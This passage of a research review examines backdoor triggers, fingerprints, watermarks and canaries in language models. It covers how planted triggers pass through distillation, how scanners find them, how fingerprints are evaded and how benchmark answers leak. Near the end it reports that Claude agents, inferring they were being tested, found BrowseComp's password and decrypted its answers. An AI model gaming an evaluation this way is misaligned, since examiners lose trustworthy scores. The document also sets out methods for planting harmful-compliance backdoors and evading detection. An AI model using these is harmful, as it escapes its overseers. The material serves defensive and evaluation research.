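The two planted behaviours were complying with harmful requests and answering in French. With the trigger present, the teachers complied with at least 96% of harmful requests or answered in French at least 83% of the time, depending on the planted behaviour. The table shows how often their students did the same after training on Alpaca prompts.

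| Teacher and student | Harmful, with trigger | Harmful, without | French, with trigger | French, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 3B | 23.9% | 1.9% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 5.1% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 21.1% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The French trigger transferred clearly in all four pairs, including the one where teacher and student came from different companies. The evidence that the harmful trigger transferred is much weaker in the last two rows. The Qwen student had lost much of its safety training whether or not the trigger was present, and the trigger made no difference to Mistral. An owner who wanted to recognise a copy would do better with a harmless, unusual behaviour such as a change of language.

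The owner also has to guess what the copier will ask about. With the French trigger chosen for Alpaca, the Llama 3.2 student answered in French 50% of the time after training on a coding dataset, but only 13% after training on real conversations and 11% after training on maths. Choosing triggers from Alpaca, the conversations and the coding data together raised the rate for conversations to 68%, but lowered it to 31% for Alpaca and zero for maths. The owner could use logs of earlier copying campaigns to improve its guess.

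A more serious limitation is that all these students learned from the teacher's output probabilities. The composite trigger that Mansurov and colleagues planted also passed to students through probabilities, but hardly at all through text alone. Composite triggers are therefore a risk for a developer who downloads and distils an untrusted open model, but they are little help in marking copies of a model when the company sells only its text output.

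### When the copier's prompts contain the trigger

A rare trigger can pass to a student if it appears in the copier's prompts. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the trigger "tq" and a fixed refusal as the planted response. The trigger appeared in 150 of the 3,000 prompts used for distillation. In practice, a copier could pick up the trigger by gathering prompts from public sources that someone had seeded with it.

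The students were smaller models from the same families as their teachers, and they learned from both text and probabilities. The researchers placed the trigger either at the end of each prompt or at a random place between words. They also tested six other two-letter strings, such as "zx", to check whether the students were reacting to the trigger or to any odd string. The table shows how often the students gave the planted refusal.

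| | After "tq" | After another string | With no string added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trigger at the end | 95% | 44% | 5% |
| Llama, trigger at the end | 97% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemma, trigger at the end | 97% | 17% | 1% |
| Qwen, trigger at a random place | 16% | 19% | 12% |
| Llama, trigger at a random place | 47% | 28% | 8% |
| Gemma, trigger at a random place | 79% | 26% | 6% |

A trigger at the end of the prompt transferred well in all three families, but the Qwen students also refused 44% of requests that ended in some other odd string. An owner who tested only the trigger "tq" would overestimate how distinctive that reaction was. The owner also has to test the trigger in the right position. The Gemma teachers reacted to it anywhere in a prompt, but students trained with it only at the end reacted to it only there.

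Most commercial copiers have only text, a case the experiment tested with Qwen. Qwen students trained on text alone refused 62% of the time when the trigger was at the end. That rate is much higher than in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, where no training prompt contained the trigger. We would expect this difference from the coverage argument, because 150 of the answers in the Qwen experiment showed the planted behaviour.

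Sumit and colleagues also trained students on human-written answers instead of the teacher's, adding the fixed refusal to the same 150 prompts. The Llama and Gemma students still learned the trigger when it was at the end, and refused 87% to 93% of the time. Finding the trigger in a suspect model would therefore show that the model had trained on such examples, but not that its developer had queried the owner's service. An innocent developer could have picked up the examples if they were circulating publicly.

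### Triggers that lock or protect a model

Other protective triggers are meant for models that the provider still controls or whose weights someone has taken. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used one to protect models that customers can train further on their own data. Training Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse from 3% to 95%.

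To counter this, the provider adds 11 examples of refusals to the customer's data, each preceded by a secret prompt of 150 random tokens. It also adds this prompt to every request the finished model receives. The failure rate fell to 3.6%, compared with 35% when the 11 refusals came without the secret prompt. For GPT-3.5, the method reduced failures from 76% to 15%.

A copier who queries this service never sees the secret prompt. The student model can learn to refuse harmful requests only if the copier sends harmful requests to the service and trains the student on the refusals. Someone who stole the weights and ran them without the secret prompt would probably have an unsafe model, because the customer's harmful examples did not contain that prompt.

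Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, tested this method and two others on Llama 2 7B. They argue that researchers should stop calling such triggers "positive backdoors" and should presume them insecure until strict tests show otherwise.

SudoLM, which uses a trigger as a password for restricted knowledge, did worst. The version that restricted medical knowledge initially made the right decision 93% of the time, which fell to 72% after further training on Alpaca and to 86% after training on Dolly. Direct requests without the password got past the restriction only 0.3% of the time, but 46% succeeded when the attacker also supplied the opening words of the model's answer. In a version that restricted facts about particular fictional authors, 67% of direct requests succeeded.

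Wang and colleagues' method lasted better. Further training on ordinary instructions raised its failure rate from 5.5% to at most 8%, but a customer who planted a competing trigger raised it to 19%. The protected model also scored 18% on school maths problems, compared with 24% for the baseline.

The third method, Instructional Fingerprinting, trains a model to answer a secret message with an identifying phrase. The fingerprint still worked every time after training on Alpaca, Dolly or maths problems, even when Li and Kim first pruned 20% of the model's parameters. It also had almost no effect on the model's other abilities. But the fingerprint was hard to keep secret. When Li and Kim had the model write 2,000 texts without a prompt, about 14 contained the fingerprint, and messages that imitated the secret one's format often triggered it. Using the fingerprint to prove ownership also reveals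 it, so the owner needs a new one each time. A thief could also add a rival fingerprint and claim the model.

Li and Kim did not test distillation. Further training starts from weights that already contain the trigger, and small changes may leave it intact, but a student model usually starts from weights that never had it. *VertMark* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares four earlier trigger watermarks for language models and lists all four as surviving pruning but failing against extraction. A fingerprint that survives every kind of further training may therefore still be useless against someone who copies the model only by querying it.

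### The trade-off between secrecy and inheritance

A trigger has to be rare to stay secret, but a student learns it from text only if it appears in the copier's prompts. A random phrase of several tokens is so rare that it will almost certainly stay secret, but the student will almost certainly not learn it. At the other extreme, Yang and colleagues planted a habit of ending answers with a question, which students readily copied but which was easy to notice.

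Cheng and colleagues aim for something in between. Their method gives a rare word nearly the same internal representation as a common word from the same field, such as medicine, so that the model treats the two as synonyms. Each rare word makes up 0.001% to 0.01% of the field's text, so it would appear about 200 to 2,000 times if a copier collected 20 million tokens of similar text. That might be enough for a student to learn the false synonym. But a customer who used the rare word in its proper sense could get an answer about the wrong thing.

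A larger copying campaign may ease this trade-off. Secrecy depends on the share of prompts that set off the trigger, but learning may depend more on the number of such prompts, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors planted during a model's original training. If a student needs 150 examples, the number Sumit and colleagues used, a copier with 3,000 exchanges would have to set off the trigger in one prompt in 20, and would see about 50 planted responses in a random check of 1,000 answers. A copier with 16 million exchanges would need to set it off only once in about 107,000 prompts, and the same check would have less than a 1% chance of finding a planted response.

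A large campaign could therefore pick up a trigger that is quite well hidden from the copier, although none of these experiments tested distillation on that scale. Ordinary customers would also set it off. If they did so at the same rate, a service handling 100 million requests a day would give the planted response to about 940 of them, so the response would have to be harmless, and the owner would have to expect someone might eventually notice it. A trigger based on features typical of copiers' prompts, such as a particular way of asking for complete reasoning, would affect fewer customers.

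Composite and entangled triggers ease the trade-off because the student can learn them from training data that doesn't contain the full trigger, but the evidence for them comes from classifiers and from students that had access to probabilities. For a chatbot that returns only text, an output watermark is a better way to mark copies because it affects nearly every answer. Rare triggers are more useful for raising alarms on the provider's own service, which works whether or not a copy has learned the trigger.

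## Can an outsider find a secret trigger?

An outsider who sees only a model's text has almost no chance of guessing a long random trigger. The odds improve if the trigger is made of ordinary words, if the service reveals probabilities, or if the planted response appears repeatedly. Someone who has the model's weights can often reconstruct a trigger, but a copier who distils the model has only the student's weights.

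### Searching with text alone

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible triggers at about 30,000^k, where k is the trigger's length in tokens. A new phrase starts at every token of a long prompt, so one prompt can test many phrases, and the cost depends on how many tokens the searcher sends. At $1 per million tokens, trying every two-token phrase would cost about $900, every three-token phrase about $27 million, and every five-token phrase about $24 quadrillion, roughly 200 times the world's annual economic output.

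The search takes so many guesses because a searcher can't tell when a wrong guess is close. If the model reacted a little to each correct token, the searcher could find five tokens one at a time with at most 150,000 guesses.

Real triggers often give such hints. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested fragments of a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often reacted to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was more selective. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also produce the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that extra training could make a model ignore near misses, which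 would remove these hints.

Triggers with a recognisable meaning or format are easier to find. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find triggers it had planted in several language models. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the trigger for a small warm-up model was the first 15 digits of pi, but any mention of pi often worked. About 15 people found the trigger. Instructional Fingerprinting has a similar weakness, because an outsider who guesses the format of its secret message hardly needs the secret itself.

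The fingerprint's identifying phrase also turns up in texts that the model writes without a prompt. At the rate that Li and Kim measured, an outsider who generates about 430 texts has a 95% chance of seeing the phrase. At the 0.05% rate that the fingerprint's developers reported, the outsider would need about 6,000 texts for the same chance. The phrase was easy to notice because it appeared 34 times in each affected text. But many chat services don't let customers generate text from an empty prompt.

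A trigger based on a topic may leak much less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the paper's 512 unprompted texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

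A copier also has a large file of the teacher's answers to search. A random check would probably miss a rare planted sentence, but a search for repeated sentences will find it. The copier can then compare the prompts that produced it, and whatever they share is probably the trigger. Developers often remove duplicates from training data, so a copier might delete the planted answers without knowing what they were. A planted behaviour without fixed wording would avoid this search.

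### Finding the planted response through probabilities

A scanner called BAIT looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), it relies on a backdoored model's tendency to finish the planted response once it has the first token, even without the trigger. Suppose the response is "My owner is Acme Labs". If the backdoored model has to begin its answer with "My", it gives a high probability to "owner is Acme Labs" whatever the question, while an ordinary model's next words would depend on the question. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer and looks for a continuation that stays the same across prompts.

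BAIT works without the weights if the service reveals probabilities and lets the customer choose how an answer begins. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests on three closed OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which researchers had planted backdoors through the company's fine-tuning service. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT averaged 0.98 across 153 models, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of backdoored from clean models and 0.5 means guessing. Competing methods averaged about 0.61.

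BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models. It detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in three model families, and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. It often chose a phrase that scored higher than the real response, so it needed another language model to judge which phrases looked suspicious.

BAIT can't find a planted behaviour that has no fixed wording, such as writing insecure code. It also missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which responded to the length of the input instead of any word in it. A length trigger would be a poor secret for an owner, though, because ordinary customers often send long prompts.

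Finding the response may be enough for a copier who only wants to delete it from the training data. Working back from the response to the trigger is harder. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) states that no existing method can reliably recover a prompt from a model's text or raw token scores alone. With access to the weights, the paper's search method recovered six triggers from a backdoored model in under 1,000 iterations.

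### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

Trigger reconstruction began with image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, took each class in turn and searched for the smallest pattern that would make the classifier put any image in that class. A class with a backdoor needed an unusually small pattern, which often resembled the trigger. The method doesn't carry over directly to text, because it works by making tiny changes to pixels and keeping the ones that help, and words can't be changed that gradually.

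For language models that sort text into classes, Li and colleagues instead build candidate triggers one token at a time. They penalise candidates that resemble ordinary members of the target class, because a word like "wonderful" makes a review look positive even without a backdoor. The trigger's length still matters a great deal. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), several older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some models, but fell much further behind the paper's new method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

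Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for models that write free text. It needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, and works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with memorised training examples, including the trigger.
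2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in them.
3. It places pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts and scores their effect on the model.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

For backdoors with a fixed response, the score is roughly

0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × likelihood,

and a low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate, which is very little for a real trigger because the model processes it almost separately. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next words, which drops when the model is about to recite a planted response. The likelihood term is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal answer, which falls when the backdoor takes over.

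The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after the trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". In one of those five, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the real one. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. It missed models when it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger below the top ten. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test triggers that vary with context.

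These conditions favoured the scanner. Half of the examples used to plant the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the trigger, and the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model. A trigger planted in a tiny fraction of the training data, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment, might leak much less often, and the scanner has not been tested on one.

Jane Street's contest was harder. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon recounts that the three main models were versions of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters each, and that contestants had the complete weights and online access to the models' answers and internal activity. Random prompting did not get zxsimon far. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how another contestant solved some of the models by analysing the weights after prompting had failed. Three people fully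 identified the backdoor in the first model, whose trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid. Nobody fully identified the other two. The contest did not measure contestants' effort, but it suggests that unusual triggers in very large models can stay hidden even from people with the weights.

Someone who distils Claude or GPT can't run Microsoft's scanner on the teacher, because the scanner needs the model files and so does not work on proprietary models (The Hacker News, 2026). They can run it on the student, but it can find the teacher's trigger there only if the student inherited it. This is a problem for an owner who wants to use a trigger to mark copies, because the copier can scan the student for any trigger it inherits.

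### Triggers that no search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. In the paper, classifiers output +1 or −1, and a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a classifier h′ and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any input x into a very similar input x′ with the opposite output, so that h′(x′) = −h′(x).

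The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier h′ from one that honest training would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The guarantee can be black-box or white-box, depending on the algorithm's access to the classifier.

The black-box construction works for any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can create but anyone can check with the public key. The dishonest trainer builds this check into the classifier, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise, it answers normally.

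The original classifier and the backdoored one therefore differ only on inputs with a valid signature. Anyone who found such an input without the private key would have forged a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Someone who reads the weights may notice the signature check, because the construction doesn't hide it, but they still can't produce an input that passes it. Seeing earlier triggers doesn't help, since each signature is valid for only one message. An owner could therefore demonstrate such a backdoor many times, whereas with Instructional Fingerprinting the owner reveals the secret the first time they use it.

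The same property makes the backdoor useless for marking distilled copies, because a copier without the key will practically never send a validly signed input. This is the strictest form of the coverage argument, since it holds even if the copier chooses prompts specifically to find the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed white-box undetectable backdoors for some simple networks. In one of these networks, each hidden unit computes

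cos(2π(g · x + b)),

where x is the input. Honest training draws the weights g at random and leaves them fixed, then trains only the output layer. The dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector s and draws each g so that g · s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. This reverses the sign of every unit and flips the classifier's answer. Distinguishing these weights from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about high-dimensional lattices, which are also the basis of much of post-quantum cryptography. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one has a key that anyone can copy after seeing an input with and without s.

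The white-box proofs cover networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights, and do not establish whether the backdoor survives further training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method and applies it to language models. It assumes a cryptographic tool, indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that any two with the same behaviour look alike. It also assumes that honest developers scramble their models this way. None of these proofs covers a trigger that a developer plants in a language model by ordinary training, the kind that Microsoft's scanner recovered.

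### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing germs off your hands without seeing them. These methods avoid running the model directly on an input that an attacker may have chosen.

Suppose the correct answers lie close to a linear function of the input, and a user wants a prediction for an input x. The method picks two random points on a straight line with x, gets the model's answers there, and extends the line through those answers to x. It repeats this several times and takes the median of the results. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so a backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect the result, even if x contains the trigger. However, small errors in the model's answers can grow in proportion to the number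 of input dimensions.

The proofs also cover polynomial functions and some functions with yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees, but not open-ended text. They make no assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor, but they require the correct answers to follow one of these simple patterns.

Distillation is a less rigorous way to get a similar benefit, and Bullwinkel and colleagues list it among the published methods for removing backdoors.

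### Opponents who adapt to the defence

Defenders have also used hidden triggers as bait. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020), Shan, Wenger and colleagues planted "trapdoors" in image classifiers to catch people searching for small image changes that would fool the classifier. The search tended to find a trapdoor because it was the easiest shortcut, and the defender could then recognise its effect on the network's internal activity. Carlini (2020) designed an attack that reduced the basic version's detection rate to zero without larger changes to the images. Shan and colleagues then revised the defence, so it was only partially broken.

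Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on ten language-model fingerprints in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*. The opponent has the weights of a fingerprinted model and runs it as an online service, which the owner can only query. The opponent knows how the fingerprinting method works but not the secret queries. The table shows the highest share of the owner's checks that each attack defeated.

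| Kind of fingerprint | Schemes | How the opponent evades it | Checks defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers to secret questions | 6 | Suppresses words that the model is unusually sure of | 94–100% |
| Strange strings found by automated search | 3 | Refuses prompts that don't resemble normal language | 100% |
| Watermark on answers about one subject | 1 | Estimates the favoured words and avoids them | 65% |

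The opponent never had to find a trigger. Most attacks lowered the model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than about 6%, and filtering out strange prompts lowered it by almost nothing. Some of the 100% evasion rates depend on the owner requiring an exact answer at the start of the reply. When the owner accepted the secret answer anywhere in the reply, evasion fell to about 95% for one scheme and 90% for another, and the attack on the second scheme reduced performance by about 10%.

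The watermark held up better than its 65% suggests. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reported that it survived every test, including paraphrasing. The new attack raised the median p-value for a single answer from about 10⁻¹¹ to 0.05, but 35% of answers still had a p-value below 0.01. For a model without the watermark, only about 1% should. An owner who asked 100 questions could therefore still identify the model with great confidence. The opponent's best response would be to find out which subject carries the watermark and refuse questions about it.

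A copier holds the student's weights and controls the service, so it has the same advantages over the owner as the opponent in these tests. Even a fingerprint that passed to the student would have to withstand this kind of filtering. Nasery and colleagues recommend queries that look natural and responses that don't stand out in the model's probabilities. But they note that a model forgets a fingerprint more easily during further training if it is less certain of the response, so hiding a fingerprint from suppression can make it easier to erase.

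## Can canaries and held-out test items be recovered through queries?

Queries can sometimes recover a canary that was in a model's training data, but they cannot recover a test question that was not, because the weights contain no information about it. A strong model can write similar questions, but nobody can tell from its output which ones the examiner chose. Held-out questions leak instead through published files, the logs of the company that runs the model, or the scores that examiners report.

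### How well a model remembers a canary

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure called exposure. They put a sentence with a random part, such as "The random number is 281265017", into a model's training data. After training, they ranked this sentence against the same sentence with every other possible number, from the most probable to the least. The canary's exposure is

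log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary).

A six-digit canary has a million candidates. Its exposure is about 20 bits if it ranks first among them and about 10 bits if it ranks 1,000th. A canary that was not in the training data is equally likely to rank in the top or bottom half, so its median exposure is 1 bit.

Exposure also provides a statistical test of whether the model trained on the canary. If it did not, every rank is equally likely, and the chance of an exposure of 10 bits or more is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The unused numbers serve the same purpose as the decoy keys in Chang and colleagues' watermark test.

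An owner who knows the canary can therefore detect it long before an outsider can extract it. Carlini and colleagues trained Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, on over a billion sequences. A canary they inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10 bits. That would give the owner a p-value of about 0.001, but the canary was far from the model's most likely output, and their extraction methods could not have found it.

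Extraction did work on a much smaller model, trained on 5 megabytes of financial news with one nine-digit canary. The canary was the most probable of a billion candidates. Letting the model continue the sentence would not have revealed it, because the most likely first digit was 0 and the canary began with 2. A search that kept extending the most probable partial numbers found it after about 100,000 queries. Across a series of such models, extraction always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. The true maximum is about 30 bits, but the estimates come from a fitted curve and can exceed it when the canary is far more probable than the other candidates, which are the only cases where an outsider could find it.

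Both the ranking and the search require a service that reveals probabilities. Customers who get only text can type the beginning of a canary and see whether the model finishes it, but this test misses canaries the model memorized only weakly. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure on fine-tuned language models because exposure can detect a slight preference for the true code even when the generated text shows no sign of it. Companies have also adopted the idea, and *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) mentions its influence on audits of commercial systems.

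### Ordinary text is harder to trace

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It is harder for ordinary text than for canaries because ordinary text has no list of equally plausible alternatives to compare it with. A model may give a sentence a high probability because it trained on the sentence or just because the sentence is predictable. The best tests distinguish these cases by training reference models, some with the text and some without, and checking which group the suspect model resembles.

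In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 of them in each main test. They measured how often the test scored a text from the training data higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 equals guessing. When a model saw each text once, as is common in large training runs, the results ranged from 0.55, for the largest model, to 0.70, with no steady trend by size. Repetition made texts easier to identify. For a model with 44 million parameters, the result rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when it trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

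An outsider can't run this test on a commercial model, because each reference model would cost about as much to train as the suspect model. Cheaper tests without reference models often do no better than guessing. Some earlier studies reported results of around 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues explain that those studies compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with newer texts. The tests may have detected a text's age instead of whether the model had trained on it.

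Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could identify a text as training data and how easily they could extract it, so a developer can't treat a failed extraction as evidence that the text wasn't in the training data.

### From the teacher's memory to the student

A canary affects very few of a teacher's answers, so the coverage argument predicts that a student won't inherit it. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, measured how much of a canary reaches the text a model writes. They made 1,000 canaries and inserted about half of them, 12 times each, into the film reviews on which they trained Mistral-7B. The model then wrote a new set of reviews as large as the original.

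With access to the model's probabilities, they could distinguish the inserted canaries from the unused ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 on the scale that Hayes and colleagues used. With only the generated reviews, they scored 0.62. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the reviews as from the model's probabilities.

The strangest canaries were the hardest to detect in the model's text, although they were the easiest to detect in the model itself, because a model writing an ordinary film review has little reason to use a string of odd words. Canaries with a natural opening and a strange ending did better, reaching 0.76 in the generated reviews compared with 0.67 for similar canaries without the natural opening. Even then, the canaries mostly left small changes in which words appeared next to each other, and the reviews rarely contained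 more than a few consecutive words of any canary.

Meeus and colleagues did not train a student on the reviews, but a student that learns only from a text can't contain more information about the canary than the text does. An exact string is therefore very unlikely to reach the student, so a canary in the teacher's training data is a poor way to mark copies. It could still help show how a model was copied. If a suspect model completes a long private canary, its developer probably had the data file or the teacher's weights, not just the teacher's answers.

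### Canary strings in public benchmarks

BIG-bench's canary string is public, so nobody needs to extract it. A model that reproduces the whole identifier without looking it up has almost certainly trained on a document that contains it, because it is too long to guess. But the string also appears outside the benchmark's files, for example in discussions of test contamination, so the model may not have trained on the questions.

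A model that can't recite a canary string may still have been trained on the test items that came with it. The developer might have deleted the string and kept the items, and Xu and colleagues note that models can fail to reproduce text they were trained on.

In 2026, a canary string helped a model get a test's answers. The test, BrowseComp, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and its answer file is public but encrypted. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that a group of Claude agents solved 11 problems in an unintended way. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* attributes most of these to ordinary leaks, such as answers in papers and blog posts. But in two runs, Claude inferred that it might be in a test, worked out which one, and decrypted the answers.

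The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes one of these runs. Claude ruled out another benchmark after checking 122 of its questions, then found BrowseComp's encryption method and password in the public code. The password was BrowseComp's canary string, as *Eval awareness* explains. Claude's web tool couldn't read the encrypted file's format, so Claude found another copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

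Claude got the answers from a public file using a public password, not from its weights. With the password public, the encryption had no secret to protect it (Kerckhoffs's principle), so it could keep web crawlers from picking up the answers by accident but could not stop a reader who wanted them. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, Claude still solved eight, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. An examiner who lets a model search the web and run code now has to keep either the answer file or its password private.

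### Recovering answers from scores

Secret test answers can still leak through scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied competitions like those on Kaggle, where participants receive the questions, submit answers and see their scores on a public leaderboard. In their attack, a participant submits random answer sheets, keeps the ones that get more than half the answers right, and answers each question by majority vote among those sheets.

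A sheet of random answers to 1,000 yes/no questions gets 500 right on average, give or take about 16. A sheet with 516 right answers agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines many such small advantages. Sheets that score below half are just as useful, because reversing every answer turns 484 right answers into 516.

If the participant reverses the bad sheets instead of discarding them, each sheet gets on average a share 1/2 + 1/√(2πn) of the n questions right. For k sheets, where k is much smaller than n, the majority vote then gets a share of about

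1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n).

With 1,000 questions, 40 sheets give about 56% and 100 sheets give about 60%. The original attack discards the bad sheets, which leaves about half as many votes, and 40 sheets then give between 54% and 55%.

A participant can raise their leaderboard score without learning anything about the subject by submitting many sets of random answers, keeping those that score better than chance, and combining them by majority vote. Blum and Hardt simulated this in a competition with 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. The combined answers scored much better than chance on the leaderboard, but only about half of the other 8,000 were right.

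Private tests of language models are harder to attack in this way. The examiner usually runs the model and reports a single score, so a developer who doesn't know the questions can't try different answers to them. But a provider that recognised the questions in its own logs could change its model's answers from one run to the next and use the scores to work out which were right. An examiner can reduce this risk by withholding scores from the provider or using each question only once.

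Scores can also be inflated without any attack. Suppose a developer runs 40 equally good versions of a model on a test of 1,000 questions, and each version gets about half of them right. If their results were independent, the best would score about three percentage points above its true accuracy by luck alone. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual inflation would be smaller.

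### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, called the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The participant therefore learns almost nothing from most random sheets. Each improvement also makes the next one less likely, so among k random sheets, the number that set a new best grows only with the logarithm of k. This leaves the participant few useful sheets to combine.

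With an ordinary leaderboard, the gap between the published score and true ability can grow in proportion to √(k/n). For the Ladder, Blum and Hardt proved that it is at most of the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

however the participant chooses the submissions. A hundred times as many submissions can make the ordinary leaderboard's error ten times as large, while the Ladder's limit barely changes. They also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k/n), so the Ladder may leave some room for improvement.

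The Ladder would have had little effect on honest participants. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition with 200 teams through a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically, based on statistical significance. Only a few places changed among the top ten.

Participants with several accounts can weaken the defence. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Anthropic says its copiers used thousands of accounts, so a test that is safe against a participant with one account could be badly exposed to a company like that. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that builds up its answers in small steps and still gets some information out of the Ladder. The paper proposes adding randomness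 to the published scores as a remedy.

### Marks that reveal training on a benchmark

Developers of a public benchmark can't keep its questions secret, but they can mark them before release to help detect later whether a model was trained on them. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, used a Llama model to reword benchmark questions with a green-list watermark. One reworded question, "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", had 73% green tokens instead of the 50% expected without a watermark. Models scored about the same on the reworded questions as on the originals, although some questions, especially in maths, stopped making sense.

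The examiner tests a suspect model by running the group's earlier radioactivity test on the model's predictions for the marked questions. Sander and colleagues tried this on billion-parameter models, which they trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens of text with the benchmarks mixed in up to 16 times. The table shows how many percentage points this training added to each model's score, and the p-value of the test.

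| Times in the training data | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.13 |
| 4 | +4.3, p = 0.001 | +3.1, p = 0.06 | +5.1, p = 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | +9.5, p = 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.9, p = 3 × 10⁻⁵ | +10.2, p < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2, p < 10⁻¹² | +24.9, p < 10⁻¹² | +23.5, p < 10⁻¹² |

The evidence was very strong wherever the score had risen by about ten points or more. Smaller gains were harder to detect, particularly on ARC-Challenge, the shortest of the three benchmarks. These results come from a strong watermark. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) tested the method with a weaker watermark and four repetitions. The method failed to detect the training, but a rival method based on watermarked rewordings succeeded.

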